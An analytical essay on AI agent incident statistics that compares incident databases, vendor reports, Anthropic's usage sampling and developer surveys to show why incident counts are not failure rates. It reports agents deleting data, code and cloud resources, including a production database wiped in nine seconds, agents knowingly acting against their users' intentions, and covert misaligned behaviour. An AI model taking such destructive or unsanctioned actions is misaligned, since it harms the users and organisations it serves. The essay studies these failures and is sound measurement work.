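Cyera, a company that sells data security products, published *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a collection of 344 verified cases involving AI systems that mattered to businesses. Halamish and Tokarev selected the cases from 7,246 public records using Claude Opus 4.7, followed by a manual review. In 188 of them, an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker. The report also counts 65 incidents in which an agent deleted data, code or cloud resources.

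Some of Cyera's figures are inconsistent. Its three incident categories add up to 218, not 188, and Cyera doesn't say whether a case can belong to more than one. It describes the 188 once as cases of harm without an attacker and once as cases involving production systems. It also repeats the claim that PocketOS permanently lost some data, though Railway very probably recovered it. The disruption category even includes robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers.

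Two months later, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promoted a new product, Agent Guardian, as an answer to such problems. Cyera therefore had a reason to count incidents generously, though many of the cases it cites are real.

| Collection | Period of the total | Main source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | May–July 2026 | News reports chosen by editors | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | 148 |
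| OECD | Up to November 2026 | News reports chosen by language models | Actual or plausible harm involving AI | About 18,935 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 12 October 2025 – 12 March 2026 | Posts on X | Signs of misaligned or covert behaviour | 698 |
| Halamish and Tokarev | September 2023 – May 2026 | Incident databases, press, research and forums | Harm to organisations without an attacker | 188 |

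### Overlapping entries

Adding these totals together would count many events more than once. The Summer Yue inbox incident has an entry in both public databases, and the Centre's collection includes an OpenClaw case that is almost certainly the same one. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry covering the Centre's whole study. Cyera drew on both public databases. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes another tracker, which only reclassifies reports from the AI Incident Database.

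A single collection can also list the same event more than once. The OECD's system adds new articles to an entry for four days, and according to its documentation, later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. This is most likely with big stories, because newspapers keep writing about them. Entries can also be added late. Yue lost her emails in February 2026, but the AI Incident Database didn't create its entry until 18 June, so a count made in May would have missed the incident.

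The rules for including incidents can change a total as much as duplicates do. Adversa AI, another security company, counts nine public cases, over fourteen months, of a coding agent destroying data. Cyera counts 65 deletions, partly because it covers a longer period and more kinds of system, but probably also because the two companies required different amounts of evidence.

### Why a count is not a failure rate

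Excluding duplicates, the number of reported losses equals the number of runs times the share of runs that cause a loss times the share of losses that are reported. A collection of incident reports provides only the number of reported losses, not the other three quantities.

Suppose a database receives 200 reports of data loss in a year. The table shows how often agents would have caused a loss under different assumptions.

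| Share of losses reported | 1 million runs a year | 1 billion runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 run in 5,000 | 1 run in 5 million |
| One in 100 | 1 run in 50 | 1 run in 50,000 |

Someone who gives an agent one job a day would lose data about every seven weeks at the highest of these rates, and about once in 13,700 years at the lowest. Duplicates matter far less, because all four rates would only halve if every event appeared twice among the 200 reports.

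People probably report only a small share of losses. Companies may keep a loss confidential, and users may restore a file from a backup and forget about it. Halamish and Tokarev say conversations with Cyera's customers suggest that most cases stay private. Cyera sells protection, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who have no product to sell, also expect substantial under-reporting.

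Dramatic incidents can be counted more than once because many people post about them. For this reason, the Centre's researchers had to check 14 viral incidents by hand.

Incident counts also depend on how much companies publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly went against its user's intentions. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 are from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three are from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that published nothing would have no cases in that group, however badly its agents behaved. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

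The Centre logged 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its fifth and last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in talk about misbehaving AI doesn't easily explain the rise. But agent use was also growing fast. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). If total agent runs grew more than 4.9-fold over the Centre's five months, reported incidents per run fell. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting could account for the increase.

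### What usage records add

Only a company that runs a model can count what agents do with it. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through its API. Claude judged each call from its context, because privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the data. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. In 80% of calls the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and in 73% a person appeared to be involved in some way.

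The 0.8% figure includes all irreversible actions, whether or not they were mistakes. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what the user wanted. Calculating a rate of harm would also require knowing how many of these actions were wrong. A billion tool calls would include about 8 million irreversible actions. If one in 10,000 of those were a mistake, there would be 800 mistakes, and if one in 100 were, there would be 80,000.

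The sample also can't show how many runs included an irreversible action, because Anthropic can't reliably link separate calls from the same customer into one run. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of runs with 100 tool calls would contain at least one irreversible action. Such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make the share lower. Some calls may also have come from tests with simulated tools.

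The 73% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic checked Claude's judgements and found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler, where an unsupervised mistake has more time to spread.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

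Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The interruption figures support that. Watching works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it would hardly have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds.

The records also give a rough idea of how often runs stall. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude judged that 17% happened because it was slow, hanging or doing too much. If users interrupt 5–9% of turns, that would be about 0.9–1.5% of all turns. This estimate includes some turns that were merely slow, and it may miss stalled turns that users walked away from without interrupting. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so the figure mostly describes short pieces of work in late 2025 and early 2026.

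None of these figures is a failure rate for destructive actions. OpenAI came closer when it replayed employees' Codex tasks and counted serious misbehaviour across a known number of tasks, but the tools were simulated.

### What developers and workers report

Surveys can reveal problems that never become public. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked people who build agents how their systems work. They received 306 valid responses between July and October 2025, and based their main results on the 86 that described a system in production or on trial with real users. They also interviewed 20 teams.

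Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five. Even with a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 percentage points either way. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers found many respondents through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks.

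Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. One team's agent investigated faults in live systems but could only write reports for engineers, who made any changes themselves. Others checked an agent's work in a sandbox before it reached production. These tight limits keep small errors from adding up, because a person can catch a mistake before another hundred steps build on it.

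Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge in development, based on the 38% of respondents who ranked "core technical performance" first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. That answer also covered robustness and the ability to handle more users, so fewer than 38% may have had reliability mainly in mind. But the interviews also support the claim. Some teams kept old models running because a newer one had broken their agent's workflow, which shows that a better model doesn't automatically make an existing system more dependable.

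The survey describes agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and teams may allow longer runs with the much stronger models of late 2026. The survey also leaves out projects that failed before reaching a trial, which probably had the worst reliability problems.

A more recent survey by SHL, a company that sells hiring assessments, asked about results instead of design. According to a summary carried by the OECD monitor in November 2026, employers later asked back 19.1% of the US workers they had replaced with AI, after the AI failed to perform as expected. The summary, which an AI wrote, doesn't give the sample size or separate agents from other kinds of AI. The result suggests that some employers expected too much, but it doesn't show that AI successfully replaced the other 80.9%, since their employers may have hired someone else or put up with worse work.

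Self-reports can miss failures, because a developer can't report a wrong record that nobody has noticed and may not want to mention a deletion that looks careless. Asking people to name their biggest challenge measures what worries them, which may differ from what fails most often.

### How surveys and incident counts differ

The surveyed developers mostly describe closely controlled agents, while many of the reported incidents involve agents with wide access and little supervision. Both accounts can be accurate because they cover different people. The developers in the survey were building systems for customers or colleagues, and many had deliberately removed the agent's ability to do damage. Yue used a personal agent on her own inbox, and Alexey Grigorev let a coding agent manage his live servers.

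Incident counts and surveys pick up different failures. If an agent stops halfway through an insurance form, an employee finishes it and the press never hears about it, but the team's developer may well mention the problem in a survey. A deleted database is more likely to reach an incident collection, yet it may be too rare to appear among 86 survey responses. If one system in 200 had lost a database this way, a sample of that size would miss it about 65% of the time.

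A survey could measure how often agents lose data if it asked users how many jobs they gave their agents and how many times they lost data. Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen users each gave their agent 100 jobs in a month, and ten of them lost data once. The estimate would be one loss per 100,000 jobs, with a 95% range from about one in 210,000 to one in 54,000. Users would still forget some jobs and overlook some losses, but even an estimate wrong by a factor of ten would narrow the range of possible rates far more than another thousand incident reports would.
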